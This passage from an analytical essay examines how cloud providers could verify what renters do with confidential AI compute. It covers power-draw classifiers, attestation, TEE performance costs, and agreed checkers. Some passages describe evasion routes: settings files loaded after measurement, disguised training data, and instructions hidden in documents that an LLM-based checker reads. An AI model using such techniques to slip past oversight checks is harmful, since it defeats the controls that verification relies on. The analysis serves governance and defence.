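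Kimpson and colleagues simulated all their power data, because companies keep measurements of real data centres private. Their simulated facility also devotes 90% of its AI computing power to one main workload, so a provider with dozens of customers in one building would have to meter each large customer's racks separately. More fundamentally, the method detects a regular rhythm in power use rather than training itself. Some legitimate inference, such as processing a large batch of documents overnight, may have a similar rhythm, so a provider would have to ask the customer about it.

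The three experiments also did not set out to test how a TEE affects the signal. Encrypting data takes some computation, which might change the pattern of power use, so a provider would probably have to recalibrate its classifier for confidential workloads. The pattern seems unlikely to disappear, since the chips would still have to perform the same calculations and exchange the same results.

The evidence on workload classification is therefore much better than it was in 2024, even for customers who try to disguise their workloads. Detailed verification has progressed little since Heim and colleagues' work. None of these methods reveals what a model is learning, so a provider cannot use them to determine whether the model falls under the American exemption for recommender systems. Rahman and Tajdari describe a system called WAVE that distinguishes between families of inference workloads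 with 87% to 93% accuracy. But it needs much more detailed counters, and reading them increases the running time by 1,200% to 5,300%.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Prohibitions based on purpose are the hardest to check from outside, but providers sometimes enforce them. In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew services from a unit of the Israeli military without looking at the unit's data. The case involved storage and hosted AI services rather than rented AI chips, but it shows what a large provider can learn from its own records.

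On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that the unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store recordings of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's standard terms forbid such use. Microsoft (2025) had said in May that its reviews, which included interviews with dozens of employees, found no evidence of the Israeli defence ministry breaking its terms. It hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review because the Guardian's report raised "additional and precise allegations".

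On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including storage and AI services. He said the reviewers had examined Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and had never accessed the customer's content. They had found "evidence that supports elements of The Guardian's reporting", including information about the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands.

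This is more cautious than some of the coverage. An Associated Press story carried by SecurityWeek reported that the review "had determined" that Microsoft's products were helping to carry out mass surveillance. Storage records alone could hardly establish that. According to leaked documents described by The Decoder, the Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, though it was unclear whether all of it belonged to the unit. That much data could be an enormous archive of phone calls, but it could also be many other things a military might store.

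Journalists and their sources supplied the missing information. The Guardian had worked with +972 Magazine and Local Call, and Ara reports that they relied on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from the company and Israeli military intelligence. Smith thanked the newspaper and acknowledged that some of its sources outside Microsoft had information that the company "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

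Microsoft's final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, left the findings unchanged and added that Covington and the outside technical consultants had not accessed the content either. Microsoft had also given the ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the terms. Several of the changes that followed are nontechnical. Microsoft is tightening its review of national-security customers before it signs contracts, and employees can now report concerns about how customers use its products, anonymously if they wish.

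Microsoft could have carried out much the same investigation if the unit's workload had been inside a TEE, because its reviewers used nothing that a TEE would have hidden. But Microsoft's first review had also drawn on internal documents and found no violation. The difference by September was that outsiders had told the company what to look for and roughly where. A provider cannot rely on such a leak, and without one, the absence of anything suspicious in its accounts is weak evidence that a customer has behaved well. Microsoft also had to meet a fairly low standard, since it was deciding whether to keep serving a customer under its own terms. Ruling out prohibited use to the satisfaction of a sceptical government would be much harder.

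### What the signals reveal about the renter

These signals could still expose a renter's private information. Rahman and Tajdari describe their counters as privacy-preserving because they measure physical effects without accessing the model or its data. But Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which researchers used physical signals to recover neural networks' designs and weights, as well as text that users had entered. Heim and colleagues concede that some metadata could reveal details of a customer's data. O'Gara and colleagues add that poorly designed monitoring could leak trade secrets or give governments a new way to conduct surveillance.

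The objection is stronger for inference than for training. Someone who monitors a training run learns about one company's project. *Beyond Training* points out that monitoring each query to a deployed model directly affects its users' privacy. If the Jakarta company offered its toxicity model to other laboratories, the timing of the traffic might show the London provider which laboratories were busy and when.

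The usual reply is that the provider can make the readings coarser. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier lost little accuracy when they kept only one reading in every 256, and Kimpson and colleagues need only two readings a second, compared with the current probe's ten million. An observer probably couldn't reconstruct a user's text from two readings a second of an entire rack's power draw. The same approach works for records of chip use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal in which the provider adds up a customer's chip-hours and issues a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of a legal threshold. The regulator would not need to see the daily figures.

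This seems a good answer to the worry about weights and user data, but it is less persuasive on commercial secrets. Even a coarse reading could show, for example, that a company started a large training run in March and finished it in May, which would be useful to a competitor. The provider can't obscure this information without losing the evidence it is trying to collect.

Coarsening also protects the renter better from the provider's government than from the provider. If the provider reports only a monthly total, the government learns nothing more unless it obtains a warrant for the rest. But the provider owns the building and could install a faster meter without telling anyone. A renter using a TEE no longer has to trust the provider not to read its memory, but still has to trust the provider not to measure its power draw too closely.

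## What attestation proves and what it leaves open

A provider can use power meters and billing records to tell how hard its chips are working, and sometimes whether they are training a model, but not which program they are running. Attestation could provide that information, because its evidence comes from inside the protected hardware. The optimistic argument requires that a provider be able to tell from this evidence that an agreed check ran alongside the renter's workload. Whether that is possible depends on what the hardware measures and what whoever reads the result already knows about the software.

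### How a confidential virtual machine starts

Cloud customers usually rent a virtual machine, which is a share of a physical server that behaves like a complete computer. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor itself prevents the provider from accessing what is inside. Intel's version of this technology is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. If the Jakarta chemistry company started such a machine on the London provider's server, it would go through five steps.

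1. The processor isolates the machine's memory. It generates an encryption key, keeps the key where no software can read it, and encrypts data on their way to the memory chips. The provider's hypervisor still allocates memory and handles the disk and network, but it can read only encrypted data. Gloria Z notes that the pattern of memory accesses remains visible.

2. The machine measures its software as it loads. A computer starts in stages: firmware, then a small program called a bootloader, then the core of the operating system (the kernel), and finally the applications. Before each stage runs, the machine takes a cryptographic hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes completely if one character of the code changes. It then updates a protected register:

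   new value = hash(old value joined to the hash of the next stage)

Software can extend this register but cannot set it to a chosen value. The final value therefore depends on every stage and their order, and someone who swapped the kernel could not restore the expected value afterwards.

3. The processor signs a report containing the measurement and its firmware versions. It uses a key unique to that processor, which the vendor has certified, so anyone with the vendor's public certificates can confirm that a genuine chip produced the report.

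4. The signed report includes a random number that the company has just sent. Without this number, somebody could present an old report from a machine that was in good order last month.

5. The company releases its decryption keys. Its data and models arrive in London encrypted. A key server that the company trusts checks the signature, the random number, the firmware versions and the measurement. If they are all correct, it sends the keys through a channel that ends inside the protected machine.

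The last step makes the others useful to the renter. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide from a security firm and an AI developer, describes cloud key services that decrypt data only for a machine that has passed attestation. If a provider altered the software, the machine would still run, but it would fail attestation and would not receive the renter's decrypted data.

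The procedure is also quick, taking about 1.2 seconds for a processor and a GPU together in tests by Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026). *ENCLAVEX*, their paper, reports that they skipped some of the verification because their hardware was a pre-production model. All five steps assume that the vendor guards its keys and that the chip resists attack, which the fourth premise addresses.

### Adding the GPUs

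Most of an AI workload runs on GPUs, which are separate chips with their own memory, so they need their own attestation. Schambach and colleagues describe the process for Nvidia's chips. Software inside the confidential virtual machine sends the GPU a random number, and the GPU returns a signed report on its firmware and settings. The software verifies the signature, uses an Nvidia service to check whether the company has revoked any of the certificates, and downloads Nvidia's list of correct measurements for that version of the firmware and driver. If every measurement in the report matches the list, the software accepts the GPU.

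The GPU's report shows that the chip is genuine, that its confidential mode is on and that its firmware is a version Nvidia recognises. It does not identify the renter's model or program. The only evidence about the renter's software comes from the measurement on the CPU side.

The GPU and its driver also agree on a key to encrypt everything that passes between the CPU and GPU. The GPU cannot normally read a confidential virtual machine's protected memory, so data pass through a shared staging area called a bounce buffer, where they are always encrypted. Programs can run on the GPU only after attestation succeeds (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*).

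The same white paper describes some of what a provider can still measure. In confidential mode, Nvidia disables the performance counters that developers use to study their programs, because an attacker could use them to infer what the chip is doing. The WAVE system for classifying inference relies on such counters, so it would probably stop working. Technicians can still get basic information about the card's health, which may include some of the simpler readings, such as temperature, that Rahman and Tajdari used to detect training.

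### What protection costs

Arithmetic inside a protected GPU runs at almost full speed. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) measured matrix multiplication on Nvidia's B300 at 99.8% of normal speed. But when protected chips served a language model, throughput fell by 13% to 27%. They trace most of the loss to the link between the CPU and the GPU.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, trace the slowdown in confidential mode to the small commands that the processor sends the GPU. Each command takes about 15.7 millionths of a second instead of 3.5. Their test program, which imitated a language model, needed about 180 commands for each word or word fragment, making the protected chip 2.4 times slower. When they recorded all the commands in advance and sent them as a single one, the slowdown fell to 4%.

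The slowdown therefore depends heavily on the software, and published figures vary enormously. An early study, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* by Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), found that training on four GPUs took 8.7 times as long on average. More recent studies, including *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* by Verma and Drean (2026) and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), found much smaller slowdowns.

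| Source | Hardware | Task | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Four GPUs | Training | 8.7 times as long on average; 3 times as long for a large model after tuning |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200 | Inference | Overhead of 35% to 63% |
| *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* | One H100 | Inference | Throughput 18% to 21% lower |
| Yin and Wang | RTX Pro 6000 and B300 | Inference | Throughput 13% to 27% lower |
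| Asad and Grunseid | Up to eight B200s | Inference | 1% to 3% when well tuned; 30% to 40% with standard software |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training | 10% to 13% longer; 24% longer in a test with 8-bit numbers |
| Verma and Drean | Eight H200s or B300s | Training | Throughput 18% to 32% lower |

NVIDIA claims up to 98% of normal speed for inference, which agrees with Asad and Grunseid's best results but not with what customers would get with standard software. Asad and Grunseid, Yin and Wang, and Verma and Drean also have a commercial interest in the answer, because they all work for confidential computing companies. That makes the large slowdowns Verma and Drean report for training more believable, since their employer, Tinfoil, would presumably have preferred small ones.

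Lost throughput raises the renter's bill. A week on an eight-chip H100 server costs about $6,300 at the Jakarta price. If that server lost as much throughput as Verma and Drean's H200 server, the same training would take between 8.5 and 10.3 days and cost about $1,400 to $3,000 more. That might seem cheap to a company with a valuable model but too expensive to a university laboratory.

Asad and Grunseid also found that confidential mode did not increase power use, and sometimes reduced it because the GPUs spent more time waiting. Those pauses give providers another reason to recalibrate any classifier based on power draw.

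### Protecting many chips at once

All these measurements come from single servers, but the rentals that worry governments are much larger. On the H100 and H200, one confidential virtual machine can control all eight GPUs in a server, but data passing directly between the GPUs is not encrypted. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts that data for up to eight GPUs. Nvidia's *Supported Platforms* says that, in the setup it covers, all the GPUs in a server must belong to the same confidential virtual machine. A provider using that setup could not split a server between two confidential customers.

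Nvidia's latest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protection to a whole rack. VentureBeat reported that it encrypts every connection among 72 GPUs and 36 processors, and Nvidia says the system is in full production. In October 2026, Nvidia also announced Confidential Bare Metal. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that it lets developers of leading AI models run sensitive workloads on dedicated servers in other companies' clouds.

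Connecting servers to one another is harder. In an ordinary cluster, a feature called GPUDirect RDMA lets a GPU send data to the network without going through the processor. NVIDIA's confidential modes do not support this feature (NVIDIA, 2025), so data sent from a protected GPU to another server must pass through the bounce buffer and the processor, then through the same components in reverse order at the other end.

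If the Jakarta company rented 500 H100s, it would need at least 63 confidential virtual machines and would have to check the attestation of each one. None of the studies in the table measured how much training slows down on such a cluster. Vera Rubin would reduce the number of protected groups to seven, but data would still have to travel between racks. TDISP, a newer standard for connecting devices to protected memory, should eventually remove the detour. Asad and Grunseid say their system did not yet have the hardware and driver support that TDISP needs.

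### What each side learns

When the Jakarta company checks its machine in London, it already knows what the measurement should be, because it wrote the software, built the disk image and calculated the hash. A match shows that the provider has not altered anything, which is what confidential computing was designed for.

The London provider can read the same report, but it starts with much less information.

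| Part of the report | What the renter can conclude | What the provider can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors' signatures | Genuine chips are running in confidential mode | The same |
| Firmware versions | The vendor has or hasn't patched known flaws | The same |
| Random number | The report is new | The same, if the provider chose the number |
| Measurement of the software | The renter's own code started unaltered | Some software started, and it is or isn't the same as last time |

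On an Intel processor, the measurement is a string of 96 hexadecimal digits. The provider has never seen the software and cannot work backwards from the digits to the code, so the measurement would not help it distinguish a program for predicting toxicity from one for designing nerve agents. The provider could confirm that the measurement was the same from one day to the next, but this would be reassuring only if it had some reason to approve of the original software.

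NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a malicious disk image supplied by the model's owner among the things that confidential computing does not protect against. The provider also has to make sure that the report came from the chips it rented out, because attestation identifies the software but not the particular machine that produced the report. Research described in SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) demonstrated this limitation.

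### Giving the hash a meaning

A hash becomes informative when the provider can match it to code that someone it trusts has examined. The simplest way is for the renter to publish the code, but many would see that as giving away their work. A more realistic arrangement is for both sides to appoint an auditor, who reads the code in confidence and confirms, for example, that it can only train models below a certain size.

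The auditor then has to show that the code it read is the code that produced the hash. This requires a reproducible build, in which anybody who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets an identical file. Ordinary builds often differ in small ways, such as the recorded time of compilation, and a single different character changes the hash. Gloria Z says fully reproducible builds are not yet the norm and could be especially difficult for AI software, which tends to be complex and secret. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Confidential Workload Governance* (2025) recommends but does not require them. The usual substitute is for a third party to build the software and sign a statement about how it did so, which means the provider has to trust that party as well.

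Once the auditor has approved a build, the provider can add its hash to a list of permitted measurements. Nvidia's recommended design already includes such lists. Nvidia suggests that the parties agree on approved builds, permitted network connections, logging rules and the conditions for releasing keys. It says this doesn't require unrestricted access to each other's source code, although some high-assurance deployments may still need a review.

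But Nvidia's list protects the owner of the model, who can withhold the keys from any machine that isn't on it. A provider worried about its customer has no keys to withhold, but it does control the power and the network. It could disconnect a machine that failed to produce a permitted measurement within, say, five minutes of starting. This wouldn't require new hardware features, though the renter would have to agree to it in the contract.

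The bigger practical problem is that software changes often. A company that serves a finished model to customers might update its code once a month, and an auditor could probably keep up. A research team might change its training code 20 times in a day, and each change would produce a new hash that isn't on the list. The provider also has to remove old entries when somebody finds a security flaw in them, or a renter could keep using a version known to be flawed.

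### The private AI services already in use

Apple, Google, Meta and Tinfoil have solved a version of this problem in private AI services that are already in production. According to Gloria Z, these services follow much the same pattern. The user's device asks for an attestation report, checks it, and only then sends an encrypted request. To show what software the measurement represents, the company publishes a log of its software releases or lets outsiders inspect the code.

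Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) introduced Private Processing, a service designed to run AI features such as summaries of unread messages on confidential hardware, so that Meta cannot read the messages. The security firm NCC Group (2025) reviewed the service's source code and configuration, including the proofs that let outsiders check which software images and AI instructions Meta is using. Meta has therefore put a version of the list of permitted measurements into practice for ordinary phone users.

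Renting differs from this case in who writes the code. Meta writes the software, runs the service, and wants people to believe its promise of privacy. Because the secret is the user's message, Meta can open its code to inspection without revealing it. A renter writes its own code, which may itself be secret, and the company that owns the machines is the one asking for proof.

Apple's arrangement with Google is closer to a rental, with Apple in the renter's position and Google in the provider's. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) describes how Apple is extending its Private Cloud Compute service to Google's data centres, using Intel processors and Nvidia Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode. The two companies jointly developed the software that runs the host machines and made it open source. This is good evidence that a renter and a provider can cooperate on attestation. But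 Apple has a commercial reason to be open, because it sells privacy to its customers. The Jakarta company sells chemistry, and its customers may prefer that it keep its methods secret.

Google also now lets customers of one of its confidential services have Intel check the attestation instead of Google. The government of a provider's country might want something similar, since it would otherwise have to trust the provider's word that the report was valid.

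### Settings that escape the measurement

Even when everyone agrees on the code, the measurement may not cover everything that affects what the code does. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed WhatsApp's Private Processing before its launch and found 28 problems, eight of them serious (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026).

One problem was that the system loaded a settings file after the hardware had completed its measurement. A malicious employee at Meta could have used the file to run different code, and the attestation report would still have looked correct. The measurement also left out the hypervisor's description of the server's hardware, so a dishonest host could have extracted messages. When checking the report, the system relied on outdated firmware to report its own version correctly. It also didn't use a fresh random number,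 so a single break-in could have let an attacker impersonate the service indefinitely. According to heise online's *Writing Help*, the first version had no security checks on the Nvidia GPUs.

Meta fixed 16 of the problems before launch, including these four, and partly fixed another four. It left eight minor ones unfixed and explained why. Trail of Bits regards the problems as implementation mistakes rather than flaws in the basic idea, which seems fair given how many Meta fixed. But Meta has excellent engineers and paid for two independent audits, so a provider should expect a smaller renter's first attempt to have at least as many gaps.

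In a rental, the renter could also exploit a gap like this against the provider, and might not need to do anything unusual, because training programs normally read the size of the model, the location of the data and the number of training steps from a settings file. If the measurement covers the program but not the file, a small toxicity model and a language model thousands of times larger could have the same permitted hash.

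The Confidential Computing Consortium says attestation must include every setting that affects security. For a provider, this would mean every setting that could turn a permitted use into a prohibited one. Adding the whole configuration file to the measurement would produce a new hash each time the renter adjusted its training. It might be better to write an upper limit on model size into the measured program and let the renter choose any smaller size. The auditor would then need to check the limit only once.

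### Code that changes after launch

The measurement describes the machine as it started, but its software can change afterwards. Gloria Z notes that an attacker who takes control of the kernel could alter programs or settings while the machine is running. Schambach and colleagues describe a more ordinary danger from Kubernetes, a system many companies use to manage their machines. Its administrators can enter a running confidential virtual machine with full privileges. To address this, the ENCLAVEX system measures each application when it starts and releases keys to the application rather than to the whole machine. The extra check takes about 15 milliseconds.

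Renters also change their own machines constantly. A researcher can log in, edit a file and run it again without changing the original measurement. The private AI services deal with this by leaving out remote login and the tools for installing new software. A renter might accept such a restricted machine for serving a finished model or for a training run lasting several weeks, but it would make everyday research very difficult.

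Measuring every new program as it starts, as ENCLAVEX does, would preserve more freedom. However, most AI code is in Python, so the program that starts is the Python interpreter, which runs whatever instructions a text file contains. To record what the machine is doing, the system would have to measure the text files too. The provider would then receive a long series of hashes, each for a piece of code it had never seen.

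### Data and models that arrive later

Renters usually load their models and data after the machine has passed attestation, because they don't want to send the decryption keys any earlier. The measured software can hash a model as it arrives and add the hash to the report. Gloria Z warns that if the software hashes the model too early, or doesn't fix the order of the model's numbers, two very different models could have the same hash.

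Done properly, attestation would work well for models the provider already knows. The provider could keep a list of hashes of openly available models it considers safe, and the renter could prove that its machine accepts only models on the list. If the serving software were also public and had a reproducible build, the provider would learn a great deal about the workload while users' questions stayed private. This is probably the strongest case for attestation as evidence of permitted use.

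Training is more difficult because the finished model doesn't exist when the rental begins. The Jakarta company could instead provide a hash of its training data. If a court later investigated the company, it could order the company to hand over the data and use the hash to confirm that they were the same data. But during the training run, the hash would not help the London provider tell records of drug safety tests from recipes for poisons. To find out which the data contained without seeing them, the provider would need a program inside the protected machine to read them and report back.

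## Placing an agreed checker beside the private workload

The London provider cannot read the Jakarta company's workload, but a checker could read it inside a TEE on the rented machine. Both sides would first inspect the checker's source code and agree on its hash. The checker would then send out one signed message containing its verdict, a hash of the workload it examined and a random number that the provider chose.

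The technical conditions are that the renter's software cannot alter the checker and that the workload that passes is the one that runs. The third premise of the optimistic argument also requires that the verdict reveal nothing else important. Whether this holds depends on the questions the checker answers and on what people do when the verdict is "prohibited".

### A checker from 2017

*EnGarde* (Nguyen and Ganapathy, 2017) starts from the same conflict. Intel's SGX, then fairly new, let a cloud customer run a program in an "enclave", a TEE for a single program. This kept providers from checking whether customers were, for example, using the rented machines to control a network of hijacked computers. A trusted third party could read the code instead, but Nguyen and Ganapathy thought it would be hard to find one that both sides accepted. A government could also subpoena the third party for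 the customer's secrets.

EnGarde replaces the third party with software. The provider starts an enclave containing EnGarde and the policies that both sides have agreed on. The customer uses attestation to confirm what the enclave contains, then sends its encrypted program. EnGarde breaks the program into instructions and tests them against the policies. If the program fails, the provider can stop it from running. The provider receives only the verdict and a list of the memory pages that contain code. Its host software then locks those pages so that the customer cannot change the code after the check.

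Nguyen and Ganapathy tested three policies on seven ordinary programs, including the web server Nginx. One policy required a particular version of a standard library. The other two required protections that a compiler can add against common attacks. Checking Nginx's library took about two billion processor cycles, or 0.6 seconds on their machine. They used an emulator instead of real SGX chips, partly because EnGarde needed features that the chips did not yet have.

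EnGarde therefore showed that a provider could, in principle, enforce a rule on code it cannot read. But its three rules covered only how a program was built, so software for controlling hijacked computers could pass them if its author used the right library and compiler settings. EnGarde also checks a program only once, as it loads, and examines only machine code, so it would miss the Python scripts that make up most AI software.

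### Certificates for AI workloads

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the idea for treaties between states. It considers only large AI workloads, which use thousands of chips for several months. In this scheme, chips sign "workload certificates" that record how the chips produced a result. A certificate could confirm that a model came from particular code and data, or that a particular model wrote a piece of text.

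The renter would first declare whether the job was training or inference, and where in memory the model, the training data and any user data would be. Approved system software would check whether the declaration was accurate, then test whether the declared model, data and code had the required properties, such as a passing score on a safety evaluation. The software could run these checks immediately or sign a log for a TEE to check later. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the result to a few bits so that it cannot carry much other information. The scheme also has to account for certificates that a renter deletes or never makes.

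Nobody has yet solved how to test the declaration. A checker cannot assume that a file labelled "training data" contains the data actually used in training, because the renter could have disguised other data or produced it inside the cluster. The Jakarta company's checker might approve a file of harmless molecules that is never used in the training. Baker and colleagues suggest checking whether the code is structured like a training program and whether data moves between the chips as it should, but they list detecting disguised models and data among the open research problems.

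### Tests with real models

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that tests how a model behaves. The model's owner and an auditor with secret test questions each send encrypted files to a TEE. The TEE runs the auditor's test on the model to produce a single score, then publishes a signed statement linking that score to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. People who later use the model through a TEE can confirm that it is the one that was tested. In a rental, the renter would supply the model, and the provider or its government would supply the test.

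The prototype ran the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on AWS's Nitro Enclaves. The enclaves protected only ordinary processors, so Schnabl and colleagues had to compress the model to 4 bits per weight. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic replies.

| Set-up | Word fragments per second | Cost per 100,000 fragments | Knowledge questions answered correctly |
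|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed model in an enclave | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Compressed model on the same number of processor cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Uncompressed model on a GPU, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

Schnabl and colleagues report that the enclave cost 2.2 times as much as an ordinary processor and 21.7 times as much as a GPU. The first figure matches their prices, but the second compares the ordinary processor, not the enclave, with the GPU. By the same prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of that difference comes from doing the work without a GPU, and the protected GPUs others have since tested lose far less speed.

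Schnabl and colleagues also suggest running an audit on TEEs from several vendors, so that each party can choose which result to trust. The provider would have less reason to worry about a false score, but each extra TEE would put the renter's secrets at greater risk, because a flaw in any one of them could expose the model.

Organisations have also tried this kind of test on each other. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe a 2024 pilot by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and Anthropic. It used an Nvidia H100 in confidential mode, but no real secrets. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's private models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. A researcher wrote the test using dummy versions of the model and the dataset. After Anthropic and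 the institute had read and approved the code, the TEE ran it, sent the researcher the result and shut down.

Even with everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. The machines needed only 1 minute and 11 seconds to transfer the files, run the test and return the result. People spent the rest preparing the test and agreeing to it. A research team that changed its code 20 times a day and needed approval each time would spend about nine hours a day in meetings. A checker avoids most of these meetings because the two sides have to approve only the checker, and the renter can change its own code freely.

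According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the 2024 pilot provided useful feedback but did not protect anyone's confidential assets. A test with real secrets followed in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that outside evaluators had tested one of Google's Gemini models without seeing its weights, and without Google seeing their prompts.

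The technical report *Double Blind Evals* describes how a party can hide parts of its code. The TEE must confirm that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. For Gemini, however, replacing all of Google's private functions would have taken too much engineering, so the evaluators could not inspect all the code. AVERI, the non-profit that ran one of the tests, accepted this. Trask and colleagues also acknowledge that Google, which owned the model and ran the cloud, used its own services to sign and verify the machine's attestation report.

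AVERI's staff also read and scored the model's answers. This is normal in an evaluation, but in a rental it would mean the provider's inspectors reading the renter's results. The test is good evidence that two organisations can keep their inputs secret from each other, but it did not attempt to reduce the output to a verdict. More tests are likely, since NIST, the American standards agency, is also working with OpenMined on private evaluations.

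### Facts a checker can and cannot decide

A checker is most reliable when the question it checks has an exact answer, such as whether a model's hash is on a list of permitted models. A list of *forbidden* models would be nearly useless, because changing a single weight gives a model a new hash. A contract that relies on hashes should therefore list the models the renter may use.

Amounts of computing also suit a checker. In a typical language model, training takes about six operations per weight for each word fragment. Suppose the Jakarta company trained a chemistry model of this type, with 8 billion weights, on 10 trillion fragments of text and molecular formulas:

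6 × (8 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × 10<sup>13</sup> = 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations

This is under the proposed treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup>. The checker could report "under the limit" without revealing the size of the model or the dataset. That would be useful to the provider, whose billing records gave a maximum above the limit and so could not show whether the workload stayed under it. The checker's result would still be reliable only if it had found the real model and data.

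The checker does little to verify identity, because the evidence of who owns a company is not on the rented machine. It could apply an agreed definition of a recommender system if the government accepted it.

Purpose is much harder to check because no calculation gives the answer. A checker looking for weapons research would need a classifier, perhaps a language model, to read the renter's files and estimate what they are for. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, considers a similar system, in which a language model inside a TEE helps assess research grant applications. Attestation can show which model and scoring rules the agency used, but Bicakci warns that it "does not certify that the model made a good decision". Applicants might also hide instructions to the model in their documents. A renter could do the same, since it writes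 the files that the checker reads.

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more hopeful and expects developers to be able to show that their training data contains no dangerous knowledge. That might work for a narrow list of forbidden documents, but it wouldn't help the Jakarta company, whose model has to learn from examples of poisons.

Harack also points out that the party doing the checking may need to keep secrets. A test for knowledge of biological weapons could itself contain dangerous information, and a renter that knew the questions could prepare its model for them. This secrecy conflicts with the idea that both sides inspect the checker. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping the questions secret but making the program around them open. That program would let the test run the model without reading its individual weights, and would release only "pass" or "fail". The renter would know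 how much the test could reveal without seeing the questions.

### When most flags are wrong

A checker that has to guess will make mistakes, and if prohibited workloads are rare, most of its accusations will be false. Suppose that 1 workload in 10,000 is prohibited. The checker catches 99% of prohibited workloads and wrongly flags 1% of permitted ones. Out of 10,000 workloads, it will almost certainly flag the prohibited one, but it will also flag about 100 of the 9,999 permitted ones. The share of flags that are right is

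0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 99.99) ≈ 0.0098

or about 1 in 100. These error rates are generous. The classifiers that distinguish training from inference make more mistakes than that, and theirs is a far easier question.

The share depends heavily on how common prohibited workloads are and on the false alarm rate. The table assumes that the checker still catches 99% of prohibited workloads.

| Prohibited workloads | Flags that are right, with 1% false alarms | Flags that are right, with 0.01% false alarms |
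|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 99% |

Nobody knows the true rate of prohibited workloads, but the table suggests that a provider should use such a checker only on customers it already has some reason to suspect. In a group where 1 customer in 100 is breaking the rules, half of the flags would be correct.

A second checker would help if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. With the same error rates, it would clear all but about one of the 100 innocent workloads, and about half of the remaining flags would be right. But two classifiers would probably make many of the same mistakes, because if one flags drug research as weapons research, the other is likely to flag it too.

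A "permitted" verdict is more informative. In the original example, the chance that a workload is prohibited falls from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in a million once it passes. This assumes that the checker would also catch 99% of deliberately disguised prohibited workloads, which would be difficult for a classifier whose code the renter has read.

### What happens after a flag

EnGarde blocks any program that fails its check. This is fair when the rule is exact, because customers can run the checker on their own machines first and fix whatever is wrong. If the checker can only estimate whether a workload breaks the rule, a provider that refused every flagged workload would turn away about 100 honest customers for each dishonest one. Letting customers test their work in advance would also help dishonest ones, who could keep adjusting their files until they passed.

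The provider therefore has to investigate. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues list steps of increasing severity: asking for clarification, carrying out a focused investigation, demanding more intrusive checks in a narrow area, pausing the computing and imposing partial penalties. If the checker flagged the Jakarta company because its data included nerve agents, the company could reply that a toxicity model needs them. This would be true, but someone running a weapons programme would say the same. Somebody would probably have to look at the data to settle the matter.

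The renter loses its privacy at this point, even if the TEE has worked perfectly. The 100 innocent renters in the example would lose theirs only because the checker made a mistake. The investigator is also the kind of trusted third party that Nguyen and Ganapathy wanted to avoid, and a government could subpoena the investigator's notes.

The provider might not feel free to ignore a flag, because American export law defines "knowledge" broadly. A flag that is right 1 time in 100 does not make a violation "highly probable", but a provider that never followed up its flags might seem to be deliberately avoiding the facts. Baker and colleagues suggest that, under a treaty, a provider's failure to report a violation could count as a sign of complicity. That would encourage providers to report every flag, including the false alarms.

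The two sides could reduce the harm a flag does to an honest renter by agreeing on a second, more detailed checker that runs only after the flag. It might report which category of data triggered the flag, which could be enough to clear some renters without anyone reading their files. For the rest, the contract could name an independent investigator, limit what the investigator may see, and require that the provider receive only the conclusion. Some honest renters would still have to show their work to the investigator.

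### What repeated verdicts reveal

A yes-or-no verdict reveals at most one bit of information. A model with 8 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, contains 128 billion bits, so a year of daily verdicts could reveal only a tiny fraction of it. The verdicts themselves therefore pose little risk to a renter whose main fear is the theft of its weights.

A few bits can still reveal a lot if the provider chooses the questions. Twenty different yes-or-no questions about a model's size could distinguish about a million possible sizes. So besides limiting the answer to one word, the parties have to fix the question and decide how often the checker may answer it.

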